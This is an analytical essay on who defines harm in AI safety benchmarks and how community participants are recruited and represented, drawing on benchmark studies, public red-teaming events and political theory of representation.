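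Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold, of 0.1%. The others depend on a reference score, taken from whichever of the two best-performing small open models did worse. A chatbot is Good if its score is between half and one and a half times the reference, and Poor if it is at least three times the reference. If the reference is 2%, a chatbot that scores 2% is Good. If small open models improve and the reference falls to 0.5%, the same chatbot becomes Poor without having changed. This raises the standard as technology improves, but it also makes the acceptable amount of harmful content depend on how other models perform, and nobody asked the people affected how much they would tolerate.

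Outsiders had their greatest influence on the prompts. MLCommons knew that its suppliers' Hindi prompts relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture, so it asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, journalists, psychologists and researchers to produce 1,000 prompts for each category, which became part of the Hindi benchmark, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. The participants could change how the benchmark tested for hate in Hindi, but the definition of hate already existed.

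Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say a global, multilingual team wrote the standard, but in American English and in line with American cultural norms. They also list the lack of a public comment period among the benchmark's limitations.

### How far a score is from harm

AILuminate's categories are hazards, meaning possible sources of harm. Ghosh and colleagues state that they didn't develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm, but someone reading a risk label may not notice the difference. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found a similar gap in much of the field.

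For example, a researcher who is worried about hate writes prompts that might provoke hateful answers, and uses the model's answers as a proxy for hate in the world. The researcher then reduces those answers to a refusal rate or a toxicity score. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users don't necessarily suffer half as much harm, because nobody has established how the score relates to what happens to people.

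Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) tested only for kinds of risk that their designers had defined beforehand. Pass/fail rates were the main or only measure in 166 (79%), and 143 (68%) tested single exchanges rather than conversations. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they set the boundaries between levels. In 79 (38%), the definitions or measures were tied to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

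One of their proposals is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often people really make that kind of request. In one benchmark, the older Anthropic model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 5 in 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate. Multiplying the failures (2.2% and 4.9%) by these frequencies gives roughly 11 bad answers per million requests about self-harm or anything else, and 69 for hate. Two refusal rates that look much alike therefore hide a sixfold difference. (The paper's results for violence and sexual content are higher still, but its arithmetic appears to mix up the frequencies of the two.)

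Weighting harms by how often they occur in use gives a better estimate of how much bad content users see in total, but it counts against small groups. Requests that insult a community of 50,000 people will always be a tiny share of a chatbot's traffic, however much the answers hurt. Weighting by severity could correct for this, but somebody has to decide how severe each harm is. Yu and colleagues faced this problem when they built a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health. They took four levels of severity from a clinical assessment and used experts' judgements to turn them into numbers, which put the second-highest level at 0.4 of the highest. Teenagers were represented in the calculation through survey data on how common each problem was.

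Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state whether their judgements of harm are based on the values of experts, a policy or an affected community. They also want affected communities to check whether test scenarios resemble harms their members experience. Readers would then know whose judgement a score reflects, but neither step would make the communities agree, and raters often disagree about the same answer.

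### Whose harm safety research mentions

Leading developers' frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities have a narrower scope than AILuminate. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that companies design them internally, without consulting communities, and focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Most of the frameworks have no threshold for racial harm, although NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes.

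Silva and Oduro see this as a problem of representation. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who wrote that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he were humanity in general. If AI safety does the same, they argue, it will class as catastrophes only the harms that could reach him, and harm to Black people will count as "bias", a lesser problem that belongs to AI ethics.

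Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. In a second round, they recorded which harms and communities the safety and ethics papers mentioned. The analysis identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

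None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its title or abstract, while at least 77 ethics papers named these communities. Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only in passing. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Another 37% of the safety papers mentioned no harm of any kind. About 1% of the safety papers used data from human participants, compared with 10% of the ethics papers.

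The labels seem fairly reliable. A model from a different company agreed almost perfectly with the first on which papers named Black communities. One of the two researchers checked the disagreements and found four errors on this point, all papers that the first model had missed.

The zero is harder to interpret. Silva and Oduro's coding rules classify research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper studies it mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. Papers about racism in chatbots were therefore likely to be excluded from the safety category before the count. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this makes part of the result true by construction, and add checks meant to avoid the problem. The most useful check covers all 254 papers that focus on race, however they were classified, and only three of them described racial harm in the language of safety. The pattern held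 even for research showing that filters against toxic language, which are safety measures, harm speakers of African American English.

Many safety papers are also about techniques and contain little about people of any kind. More than a third concerned interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Few covered catastrophes. Silva and Oduro counted only 28 papers (1.3%) on dangerous capabilities, biological risk, scheming models and ways of controlling them, so a focus on disasters that would affect everyone does not easily explain why safety researchers would neglect Black communities. The 91 safety papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness are a fairer comparison because their subject includes biased outputs, and race had no substantial place in any of their abstracts.

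Silva and Oduro's study is good evidence of what safety researchers choose to highlight in their abstracts, but much weaker evidence of what benchmarks test. An abstract can't show whether the full paper discusses race, whom the researchers consulted, or whether a method protects Black users without naming them. The study also left out workshops, industry reports and the conference tracks reserved for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish new tests for harm.

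### Public red teaming

Outsiders have mainly taken part in evaluation through public red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave and report what they find. The practice comes from computer security, where hired attackers look for weaknesses before criminals do. In August 2023, leading developers opened their language models to this kind of testing at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference, in an event the White House had announced that May. The organisers opened participation to the public but used categories of harm that experts had set.

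Researchers who observed the event and interviewed 28 people involved in red teaming, including professionals, amateurs and educators, found two ideas of the public's role. On the instrumental view, public feedback is a tool for improving a system, and a company turns people's worries into something it can use, such as a dataset or a rate of policy violations. On the deliberative view, feedback is part of public oversight. People can start by discussing a system's bad answer and go on to discuss who should control the technology and whether they want it. The researchers think democratic governance needs both kinds of feedback.

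Adversarial Nibbler, a competition that began in July 2023, is an example of instrumental participation. Members of the public submitted prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. MLCommons later used some of these prompts in a pilot test for image models, but Ghosh and colleagues explain that the team first filtered them by hand for fit with its chosen taxonomy. That filtering would have excluded any harm that fitted none of the categories.

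A February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, was closer to the deliberative kind. Its organisers borrowed from DEF CON but put collaboration ahead of attack, an approach they called purple teaming. Participants tested models and explored how they might use AI in important areas of Black life. One participant felt the material was too advanced for a room of beginners, and thought people needed to learn what the systems could do to them before they could influence anything.

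Interviewees had mixed feelings about such events. A community college student who had taken part in a competition liked the idea of shifting power, but suspected that companies valued the data they collected more than the participants' opinions. A DEF CON participant said that many people in their community had never heard of the event. An industry practitioner pointed out that users who press a chatbot's "thumbs down" button can't find out whether it affects later training. Testers who worked outside official events risked losing their accounts or being sued, since American law gave them no specific protection. The interviews show what people hoped for and feared, but not how often a public finding changed a model, let alone a definition of harm.

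### The case for experts and central definitions

The journalist Walter Lippmann argued a century ago that modern life was too complicated for ordinary citizens to hold an informed opinion on every public question, and that experts should do much of the governing. One organiser of a community red-teaming event took a similar view of AI, and thought that most people do not want to be involved in the details of how it works but want to be protected.

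A common definition also makes results comparable. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't easily compare them if one developer tested for harm as Londoners see it and the other as Texans do. If forty communities each had their own benchmark, the hospital would have forty scores for each model and no obvious way to combine them. Central definitions can also protect minorities. In a town where most people consider abuse of gay residents harmless, a local definition of harm might leave out abuse that AILuminate's hate category covers.

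Comparability only requires everyone to use the same definition of harm, so a definition that affected people had helped to write would work as well in a benchmark as one written by engineers. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, called for more people from outside the AI industry to help develop standards, because standards rely on value-laden ideas such as freedom from harmful discrimination. A common minimum definition could also have local additions. MLCommons plans benchmarks for particular regions and languages as part of its assurance programme.

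Legal clarity is another advantage, because a company can find out what the law forbids much more easily than what every community finds offensive. Vidgen and colleagues gave priority to harms that countries widely recognise as crimes, and consulted model criminal codes written for states recovering from war. They left out littering, speeding and breach of contract. This approach gives annotators and companies a reasonably firm rule, at least for murder and fraud. But the law was only one of three grounds for including a category. The other two were "particularly heightened" risks to society and to individuals, and people have to judge which risks qualify because criminal codes don't define them.

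The case for relying on experts is strongest for severe risks that nobody has yet experienced, such as a pandemic started with a chatbot's help. Tests for these risks are meant to help prevent the harm, so evaluators can't wait for testimony from people who have suffered it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew on specialists from its member companies and on outside researchers in AI and biology when it classified tests for biological risk. Specialists can also spot dangers in everyday conversations that other people miss. MLCommons asked Stanford psychiatrists to review answers about suicide and self-harm because an average annotator might not recognise which ones were dangerous.

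Virologists can say which answers would help someone grow a dangerous virus, but that expertise doesn't settle how cautious a model should be. If a chatbot refuses more questions about viruses, it may prevent an attack, but it will also turn away nurses and biology students, and virologists have no special authority on how to weigh one against the other. For some of AILuminate's other categories, it is unclear who the expert would be. No profession has comparable knowledge about whether a chatbot should be free to demean people who have been to prison, although former prisoners could say a good deal about how such talk affects them.

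## Who is actually recruited to speak for a community?

The easiest way for a company to find former prisoners to consult is to call a charity that works with them. The charity's staff would probably think of people who speak well, answer their phones and have said yes before. Nobody would have done anything wrong, but a man who left prison last month and avoids charities would have almost no chance of being invited.

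Critics say that participation elevates a few voices. Some selection is unavoidable because no workshop can include everyone, but the more serious criticism is that the usual ways of recruiting favour some kinds of people over others.

### Organisations and personal contacts

The most detailed evidence comes from *RelAItionship Building*, a 2025 study of how 37 AI projects found their participants. Many projects used more than one route. Twenty-two recruited through organisations such as charities, universities and advocacy groups, 17 through adverts, social media or other mass media, ten through personal contacts and six through events. AI researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects, and participants started it in five.

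People who would use the system took part in 24 of the projects, and people who supplied or labelled data in 23. People subject to the system's decisions took part in only 14. One hospital project, for example, left out the patients whose care its tool affects, because they were hard to involve and less directly connected to the tool than the staff who use it.

These counts show the range of practice better than how common each practice is, because the researchers picked projects for variety and stopped when they found no new kinds of recruitment. They also had to rely on each project's published account, which in 20 of the 37 cases didn't explain how the project had found all the groups that took part.

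Delgado and colleagues found something similar in the 80 projects they studied. In 47 of them, the leaders guessed at people's backgrounds and then took whoever was at hand or whoever volunteered. One interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects built a relationship with a community and used that relationship to help choose participants. The later of the two studies took some of its cases from the earlier one, so their findings are not fully independent.

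*RelAItionship Building* also includes interviews with five researchers, all of whom had relied heavily on personal contacts. Approaching strangers often failed, and one interviewee's colleague had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a single collaboration. Another interviewee had learned to write to a nonprofit's director of advocacy or programmes, because an organisation with such a post probably had time to collaborate. That is sensible, but it favours organisations that can afford a director. A small, informal group of parents won't have one, and people who belong to no group are even harder to reach.

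Researchers still have good reasons to go through organisations. Organisations already have people's trust, which researchers often lack, and they know how to run a meeting that won't upset those who come. One interviewee with a technical background admitted that their team had none of the skills needed to approach community members directly.

The interviews themselves illustrate the problem. The researchers wrote to ten people they already knew of, and five agreed to talk. The researchers acknowledge that their networks influenced who took part.

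### Who says yes

Once an invitation goes out, people select themselves. A cleaner might lose four hours' wages by attending an unpaid afternoon workshop, while a retired teacher would lose very little. Paying participants helps, but a partner organisation also needs funds for its staff and for coordination, as one interviewee in *RelAItionship Building* pointed out. The same interviewee had found that an unexpected offer of payment can come across "like weird marketing research". Some projects let people take part online or at hours that suited them, which removed one obstacle for people with a good internet connection.

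Approval requirements also exclude people. One interviewee left out a relevant group because getting the approvals could have added years to the study. The interviewee regretted this, thinking that even a small and biased sample would have been better than nothing.

There is less evidence about language. The database that accompanies the study records who started the recruitment and by what route, but has no separate field for the language of the invitation. Language could matter, though. For example, an English-language workshop in London about religious insults will miss a grandmother who hears them in Bengali, and her English-speaking granddaughter may not know the words.

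Practitioners are often aware that their samples aren't inclusive. *RelAItionship Building* cites interviews by Kallina and Singh in which 70% of practitioners said theirs weren't.

### The same people again

Communities dislike researchers who collect what they need and leave, so *RelAItionship Building* recommends long relationships. Some senior academics maintain ties with nonprofits for years and find projects there for their students. This is probably fairer to the nonprofits, but it also means the same organisations are asked again and again. One interviewee deliberately approached strangers because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests".

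Several papers can rely on the same few community contacts, as happened in a group of projects led by Microsoft researchers. According to *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026), an international NGO recruited three disability organisations, which represent people with dwarfism or people with vision impairments. Each had a project lead, who made the final decisions about a collection of 400 photographs showing how members wanted AI image generators to portray them. Two of the three leads belonged to the community their organisation represents. The same collaboration then supplied material for at least three papers in 2026, on licensing the photographs, scoring AI-generated pictures and detecting harmful ones. Any agreement among those papers about how blind people want to appear would therefore largely reflect the same conversations.

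The scoring project, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), describes how one of the organisations consulted its members. The organisation represents more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments in 250 Kenyan schools and colleges. It began with a workshop of 16 people, then made field trips to towns and villages and consulted more than 50 people. After three months of consultation, the project lead alone rated AI-generated pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings to train a model that scores new pictures on the community's behalf.

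The researchers argue that the lead had earned the authority to rate for everyone by building consensus first. The consultation went beyond a single afternoon with a few volunteers, but that doesn't settle whether consultation can give someone that authority. The ratings were also only moderately consistent. When the lead rated some of the pictures again six months later, agreement with the earlier ratings was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Because only one person rated the pictures, the ratings don't measure how much the other members would have disagreed.

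### People who stand in for the community

A proxy stands in for affected people without being one of them or being chosen by them. Delgado and colleagues found that AI designers used proxies in several ways. Teachers played children in a project on educational robots, and trained actors played patients in a project on a health counselling bot. Some teams relied on design specialists to carry messages between the engineers and the participants. A technical researcher on one project recalled, "I hardly got to talk to them at all."

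Companies also ask employees who share a background with the community they want to consult. DisaBench, a benchmark on disability, recruited people through an employee network. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees conceded that people who work in technology are unusual members of any group. But these employees still notice problems that are obvious to anyone who grew up as they did, and a company can ask them the same day.

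Proxies are harder to object to when researchers use them to protect the people the proxies replace. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) argue that filters for harmful pictures need a separate definition of harm for each community. They tried this for blind people and people with dwarfism. Five "disability experts", researchers in human-computer interaction who had worked with the communities for a long time, did most of the work. They tested image generators for recurring faults and defined six kinds of harm for each community. The list for blind people includes blindfolds in everyday scenes and white canes held wrongly. The list for people with dwarfism includes adults who look like children and people portrayed as elves.

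Two disability organisations then checked and refined these guidelines. Community members had also written 400 descriptions of everyday scenes for each group, which the team used to generate 2,400 test pictures. The experts found harm in 32% of the pictures for blind people and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism. Existing filters had passed all of them as safe.

Xu and colleagues deliberately limited the community's role. Finding an image generator's faults means looking at many degrading pictures, and they cite warnings that this can damage people's mental health and feel exploitative. They describe the limit as an ethical safeguard, not a way of excluding anyone. This is a good reason, because it is a lot to ask a woman with dwarfism to sort through hundreds of pictures, some of which mock her body, to improve a company's product.

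But the arrangement has a drawback, because it is easier to correct a finished list than to think of a harm missing from it. Some items are also open to dispute. The guidelines count pictures of people with dwarfism wrestling for a non-disabled audience as harmful, but a professional wrestler with dwarfism might well disagree. A company could instead let community members decide whether to do this work, with pay and support for those who want it.

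Xu and colleagues, a team of five researchers, labelled the pictures themselves, although they write in their abstract that disability communities consider roughly 35% of the pictures harmful. Three of the researchers agreed well with one another on a sample of 100 pictures for each community, which suggests that they applied the guidelines consistently. Their agreement doesn't show that blind people or people with dwarfism would have given the same labels.

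Software can also serve as a proxy. In some of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, participants trained a model on their own choices, and the model then voted on their behalf. One researcher noticed that people's priorities changed during the training. They might first want resources near their own homes and then start to think about poverty elsewhere, so it was hard to say which preferences the model should have learned.

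A company can skip recruiting participants and tell a language model to answer as, for example, a man with Down syndrome. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites research showing that these personas often rely on stereotypes, a serious fault in a tool for finding harm. *Justice After Identity* (2026) accepts that they could help policymakers anticipate objections, but describes representation without voice or accountability as "technocratic ventriloquism".

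### The chance of missing a minority

If one in ten members of a community sees a certain harm differently from the rest, a workshop of twelve randomly chosen members has a 28% chance of including none of them, as with the religious minority in the earlier example.

Now suppose these members are half as likely as the others to attend, perhaps because more of them work in the evenings. For every 100 people in the community, the ten now count as five alongside the other 90, so they make up 5 out of 95 likely participants, or about 5.3%. The chance that a workshop of twelve includes none of them rises to 52% ((90/95)¹²). The chance that exactly one attends is 35%, and she would have to disagree with eleven other people.

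| Size of workshop | Chance of missing the minority if everyone is equally likely to attend | Chance if the minority is half as likely to attend |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | 52% |
| 30 | 4% | 20% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 4% |

Recruitment through organisations can make this worse, because the table's figures apply only when each person is recruited independently. If a company invites four people from each of three clubs, and members of the same club always share a view, it has drawn three opinions instead of twelve. Even if it picked the clubs at random, the chance of missing a one-in-ten view is 73% (0.9³). Real clubs are less uniform, so the true figure would lie between 28%, the chance with twelve independent people, and 73%.

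Skewed recruitment matters mainly if the people who stay away see harm differently from those who take part. Neither *RelAItionship Building* nor Delgado and colleagues compared the two groups' views, so their evidence that recruitment is skewed, though fairly strong, doesn't show how much the skew changes a project's conclusions about harm.

Organisers can avoid leaving this to chance by deliberately picking a cross-section, as Brown recommends for small panels. Researchers call this purposive recruitment. If organisers reserve two of the twelve seats for the minority and fill them, the minority will be included, however rarely its members attend other meetings. This is the strongest answer to the calculation above and a good reason not to judge a small workshop by the standards of an opinion poll.

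Selecting participants to represent particular differences has drawbacks, though. The organisers have to know beforehand which differences matter. They can look for people who were born blind or who live in the countryside, but no register lists who will be hurt by a particular joke. Small groups also can't include every combination of differences. Four yes-or-no differences, such as being over 60 or having been blind from birth, produce 16 combinations, too many for a group of twelve. A company that chooses which critics to invite can also choose the mild ones.

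### Half a million Reddit posts

Another way to avoid a small and skewed workshop is to recruit nobody and read what people have already written. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), researchers, mostly at Google, started with 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about harm from AI and build from them a taxonomy of 12 main categories and 47 subcategories.

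The method has an advantage because the posters decided what to complain about. The taxonomy includes harms that expert lists tend to overlook, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion, or the unpredictable pay that algorithms set for delivery drivers. Participants in a workshop on "AI and hate" probably wouldn't have raised either.

But Reddit users are self-selected too. Rowe and colleagues state that they are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers say their taxonomy probably underrepresents harms to older adults, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. They also excluded posts of fewer than 50 words and all comments, so anyone who only comments is missing from the data.

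Collecting more posts wouldn't fix this. If a tenth of the people affected are half as likely to post as everyone else, they will write about 5% of the posts, whether the researchers collect a thousand or a million. A collection this large will almost certainly include some of their posts. But the model condensed the posts into about 43,000 concepts, and the researchers built the taxonomy from the 20,000 that appeared in the most posts. A harm that few people wrote about was therefore more likely to be left out, however badly it affected them.

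Rowe and colleagues recommend the method for spotting new harms quickly and deciding what to investigate, but they say interviews and workshops remain essential for understanding those harms in depth.

### Depth, and the burden of being asked

Researchers who run small workshops can reply that they want to learn why something hurts, rather than count how many people it hurts. Twelve people with a whole afternoon can explain this in a way that a survey of thousands rarely allows. In the Kenyan project, the lead explained that a picture should show learners with their hands correctly placed on a reading device, and sighted classmates studying beside them. The lead would rate such a picture highly even if the device itself looked wrong. The leads also found it hard to say whether a picture that made a disabled adult look like a child was worse than one that left out the disability, so the researchers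 stopped asking them to compare pictures and asked for one overall score for each. The researchers would probably not have learned this from a questionnaire written in advance.

This reply works well when the aim is to discover what kinds of harm exist. It works less well once a company turns the results into a filter or a benchmark, because the software will apply that list of harms to everyone as if it were complete. Even for discovery, a minority's account of harm can't come up if none of its members attend. Several small workshops that find people in different ways would probably discover more than one large workshop recruited through a single charity. Some of the projects in *RelAItionship Building* had recruited through radio, loudspeaker announcements and bus stops.

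Wider recruitment also asks more of communities. Suppose that twenty developers each consult the same community of 3,000 people every year. With workshops of twelve, they need 240 participants. With workshops of sixty, which bring the chance of missing the less available minority down to 4%, they need 1,200, or two out of every five members. In practice many of the invitations would go to people the organisations already know. One of the guides that *RelAItionship Building* cites has the title *Why Am I Always Being Researched?*

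People may refuse because they are busy or because they don't trust the institution asking. *RelAItionship Building* recommends that researchers record refusals and failed approaches, which they seldom do now. Doing so would take little effort and give readers some idea of who is missing.

Developers could also share what they learn. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* has released its ratings so that others can build on them. This may save the three organisations from answering the same questions again, but one person's ratings could then end up in many companies' products.

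## When may one member speak for the others?

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that deafness is a defect that a cochlear implant, a surgically fitted hearing device, can often correct. The developer shows this answer to a deaf woman who grew up using sign language, and she finds it insulting. She explains that she doesn't think of herself as defective, and that strangers have been telling her parents to get her fixed since she was three.

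The developer has learned from the deaf woman that the answer hurts at least one person, and why. She spoke as a witness, reporting her own experience and what she has seen. The developer still doesn't know how many deaf people would agree with her, whether they would rather have another problem fixed first, such as bad captions, or whether a milder sentence about implants would also offend them. She could settle some of these questions for other deaf people if she were their delegate, meaning they had authorised her to speak for them. Otherwise, the developer needs evidence about the others.

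| What the developer wants to know | What one witness can offer | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this harm exist? | Her own experience | Often nothing more, if she is sincere and has understood the answer |
| How common is it? | A guess | Evidence about many deaf people |
| Is it worse than other harms? | Her own ranking | Other people's rankings, or a delegate with authority to set priorities |
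| Where does acceptable talk about implants end? | The line she would draw | Evidence of where others would draw it, or a delegate with authority to agree on a line |

The elected president of a deaf association can commit its members to a priority, but her authority to do so is not evidence that a harm, such as a particular insult, is widespread.

### Speaking as a member and speaking for the group

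In *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, Townsend and Lupin (2021) draw a similar distinction between speaking *as* a member of a group and speaking *for* it. Someone who speaks for a group commits the group to what she says. If a drug company's spokesperson announces that its vaccine was 95% effective in a trial, the company has made that assertion and has to defend it.

Townsend and Lupin set three conditions for speaking for a group. The group must authorise the speaker, although it can do this informally, for instance by not objecting when she takes on the role. She must intend to speak for the group, and her audience must recognise that she is doing so.

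Townsend and Lupin take their main examples from REDD+, an international programme to cut emissions from forest loss. Its guidelines give forest communities a collective right to be consulted. In Uganda, the NGOs running the consultation divided people into groups such as bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, and invited "representatives" who had no mandate from anyone. In Nigeria, the organisers invited villagers they considered typical. Townsend and Lupin accept that inviting typical villagers might be a sensible way to find out how an average villager would react. But the organisers used them to fulfil a duty to consult the community, and the community then lost its say because officials believed it had already spoken.

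Being treated as a spokesperson can also lead someone to stop sharing their own views. Townsend and Lupin cite interviews with Aboriginal civil servants in Australia, one of whom, "Jay", said colleagues took his opinions as the Indigenous view. He told them to go and ask Aboriginal people themselves. When that didn't work, he began responding with a blank face. If the deaf woman does the same when treated as a delegate, the developer will lose her account of her own experience.

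The philosopher Wendy Salkin, by contrast, argues in *Speaking for Others* that an audience can make someone an informal representative just by treating her as one, even if she doesn't know about it. Townsend and Lupin object that this gives audiences too much power. Her view would seem to justify officials who get a community's consent by talking only to the members willing to give it.

The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Salkin thinks that before audiences treat someone this way, they should have good reason to believe that the person knows enough, is willing, and has the group's authorisation or would get it. A representative without that authorisation can't make concessions on the group's behalf. Salkin's account fits AI companies in one respect, since the deaf woman's words may shape the chatbot whether or not other deaf people chose her. That influence can give her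 duties to them, such as consulting them and tolerating their dissent, though Salkin lets people refuse such duties if they never wanted the role and the burden would be unreasonable. Neither account allows the developer to cite her approval as the agreement of deaf people.

### Why it can matter who is present

The political theorist Anne Phillips argued in *The Politics of Presence* (1995) that it matters who representatives are, as well as whether the people they represent authorised them. On this view, a hearing lawyer elected by deaf people may not represent them as well as a deaf person would. Politics is often a contest between packages of ideas, which anybody can put forward. According to Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Phillips worried that these packages leave some concerns out, and that people argue for their own concerns more vigorously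 than others would. A harm taxonomy is also a package of ideas, so the same worry applies when deaf people see it only after it is finished.

Mansbridge asks when the benefits of having representatives who resemble the people they represent outweigh the drawbacks. Her answer depends on whether a body is voting or deliberating. In a vote, a right-handed politician who fears losing left-handers' support will serve them well enough. In a deliberation about the design of surgical instruments, a left-hander has an advantage because she can draw on her own experience when the discussion goes in directions nobody planned.

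Mansbridge argues that having a representative from the group helps most when the group distrusts outsiders or when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning the issue is so new that parties and candidates haven't taken positions on it. It can also help when people have long regarded the group as unfit to govern, or when past discrimination has weakened its members' attachment to the political system. Many harms from AI raise issues this new, which is a good reason to include affected people early.

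Mansbridge's best example is from 1993, when Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate. Senator Jesse Helms had attached to an unrelated bill an amendment that renewed a design patent for an emblem with the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun objected, and enough senators changed their minds to defeat the amendment. Nobody had elected her on this issue, and without her the amendment would probably have passed unnoticed. She was a witness whose experience let her notice a harm, but the Senate still voted on what to do about it.

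The evidence on trust is more mixed. One study that Mansbridge cites found that African Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if he or she was also African American, but a similar study of women found no such difference. Mansbridge also describes how campaigners for the Equal Rights Amendment distrusted Birch Bayh, a sympathetic male senator whose young aide reportedly called them "hysterical". The campaigners rejected wording that might have saved the amendment. Mansbridge thinks a woman senator might have persuaded them to accept it, which is plausible but impossible to check.

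Mansbridge argues that a discussion should in practice include more than one member of a group, although one is enough in theory because repeating a good point doesn't improve it. Members can develop ideas together, they may not dare to voice an unpopular view alone, and a single person can't sit on every committee. Her most important reason is that members of a group disagree with each other. An Illinois commission of 16 included one Black woman when it debated a law that would require a man accused of rape to show that the woman had consented. Black women had particular reasons to be wary of such a law, given the history of lynching and racism in the police. Mansbridge couldn't tell whether the commission had discussed these concerns much, if at all.

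Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, distinguished perspectives from opinions and interests, which explains how people with much in common can still disagree. A perspective is the experience and knowledge that people have because of their position in society. It gives them a starting point for thinking about an issue but not a conclusion. An opinion is a judgement about what should happen, and an interest is what somebody stands to gain or lose. Two deaf people may share a perspective because both know what it's like to miss an announcement at a railway station, but they can still have opposite opinions about cochlear implants. If one of them teaches sign language for a living, their interests may differ too.

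The deaf woman can therefore bring the developer a perspective that many other deaf people share, but her opinion about which sentences to block remains her own. Young doubted that likeness qualifies someone to represent others, writing that it "says nothing about what the representative does". Mansbridge reports some support for this doubt, since New Hampshire had more women legislators in the 1970s than any other American state, but most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. Mansbridge also warns that likeness can make voters less vigilant. A hospital told that deaf people reviewed a chatbot may likewise stop checking what it says about deafness.

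### Whose experience reaches the room

The philosopher Linda Alcoff takes seriously the idea that only members should speak about their group, but she doesn't accept it as a general rule. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), she argues that a speaker's social position affects the meaning and truth of what she says, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have often made their oppression worse. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person stories as if she were a Native woman. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked Cameron to step aside because her books were taking power away from them, and she agreed.

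But a members-only rule requires somebody to decide who belongs to a group. Alcoff, who is half white Anglo and half Panamanian, belongs to several groups that conflict with one another, and her membership in each can be questioned. Speaking only for oneself is also a problem, because it can mean avoiding the subject. Alcoff recalls a well-known theorist who came to lecture on the politics of postmodernism. He announced that as a white man he couldn't speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and talked about architecture instead.

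Someone who has permission to speak for another person must still interpret what that person wants. Alcoff's partner had to do this when she asked her partner to speak for her in a hospital delivery room. The deaf woman has to do it for many more people. She has signed since childhood and may know little about people who lost their hearing at seventy, but if she says nothing about them, hearing engineers may decide for all of them. She can at least tell the developer which deaf people she knows about.

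An outsider is sometimes the better choice. Salkin mentions cases where members would find the task too burdensome, ask an outsider to speak, or be exposed to serious harm if they spoke. A man who has hidden his prison record from his employer, for example, can't easily testify about insults to former prisoners. In Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin names the celebrity Kim Kardashian as an informal representative for prisoners.

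Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, also a philosopher, is concerned with which members get asked. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he recalls a journalist, Helen, who offered to hand him a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together. The advantages that set him apart from the people in the story also made him more likely to be asked to speak for them.

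Táíwò thinks that deferring to whichever member is present encourages "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged people control its agenda and resources. Deferring also lets everyone else avoid responsibility. The developer's staff, for example, could stop thinking about deafness once the deaf woman has approved the chatbot's answers.

Táíwò argues from his own life and from how immigration and education select people, but doesn't measure how often people who are consulted disagree with those who aren't. The evidence on how AI projects recruit makes this kind of selection likely, but it doesn't measure that disagreement either. Táíwò also admits that deference is often better than what came before. Asking one deaf professor is probably better than asking nobody, provided the developer doesn't assume that a deaf cleaner who left school at 16 would give the same answers.

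### A claim that others can reject

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) treats all representation as a claim that somebody makes and others may reject. The cleaner can therefore reject the professor's claim to speak for her. Even an elected representative's claim can be rejected. In making a claim, a *maker* presents a *subject* to an *audience* as standing for an *object*. The object is a portrait of the people concerned, whom Saward calls the *referent*, and it is always selective.

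For example, the developer (the maker) might tell hospitals that may buy the chatbot (the audience) that the professor (the subject) represents a deaf community that dislikes any talk of cures (the object). The actual deaf people, including those who would welcome a cure, are the referent.

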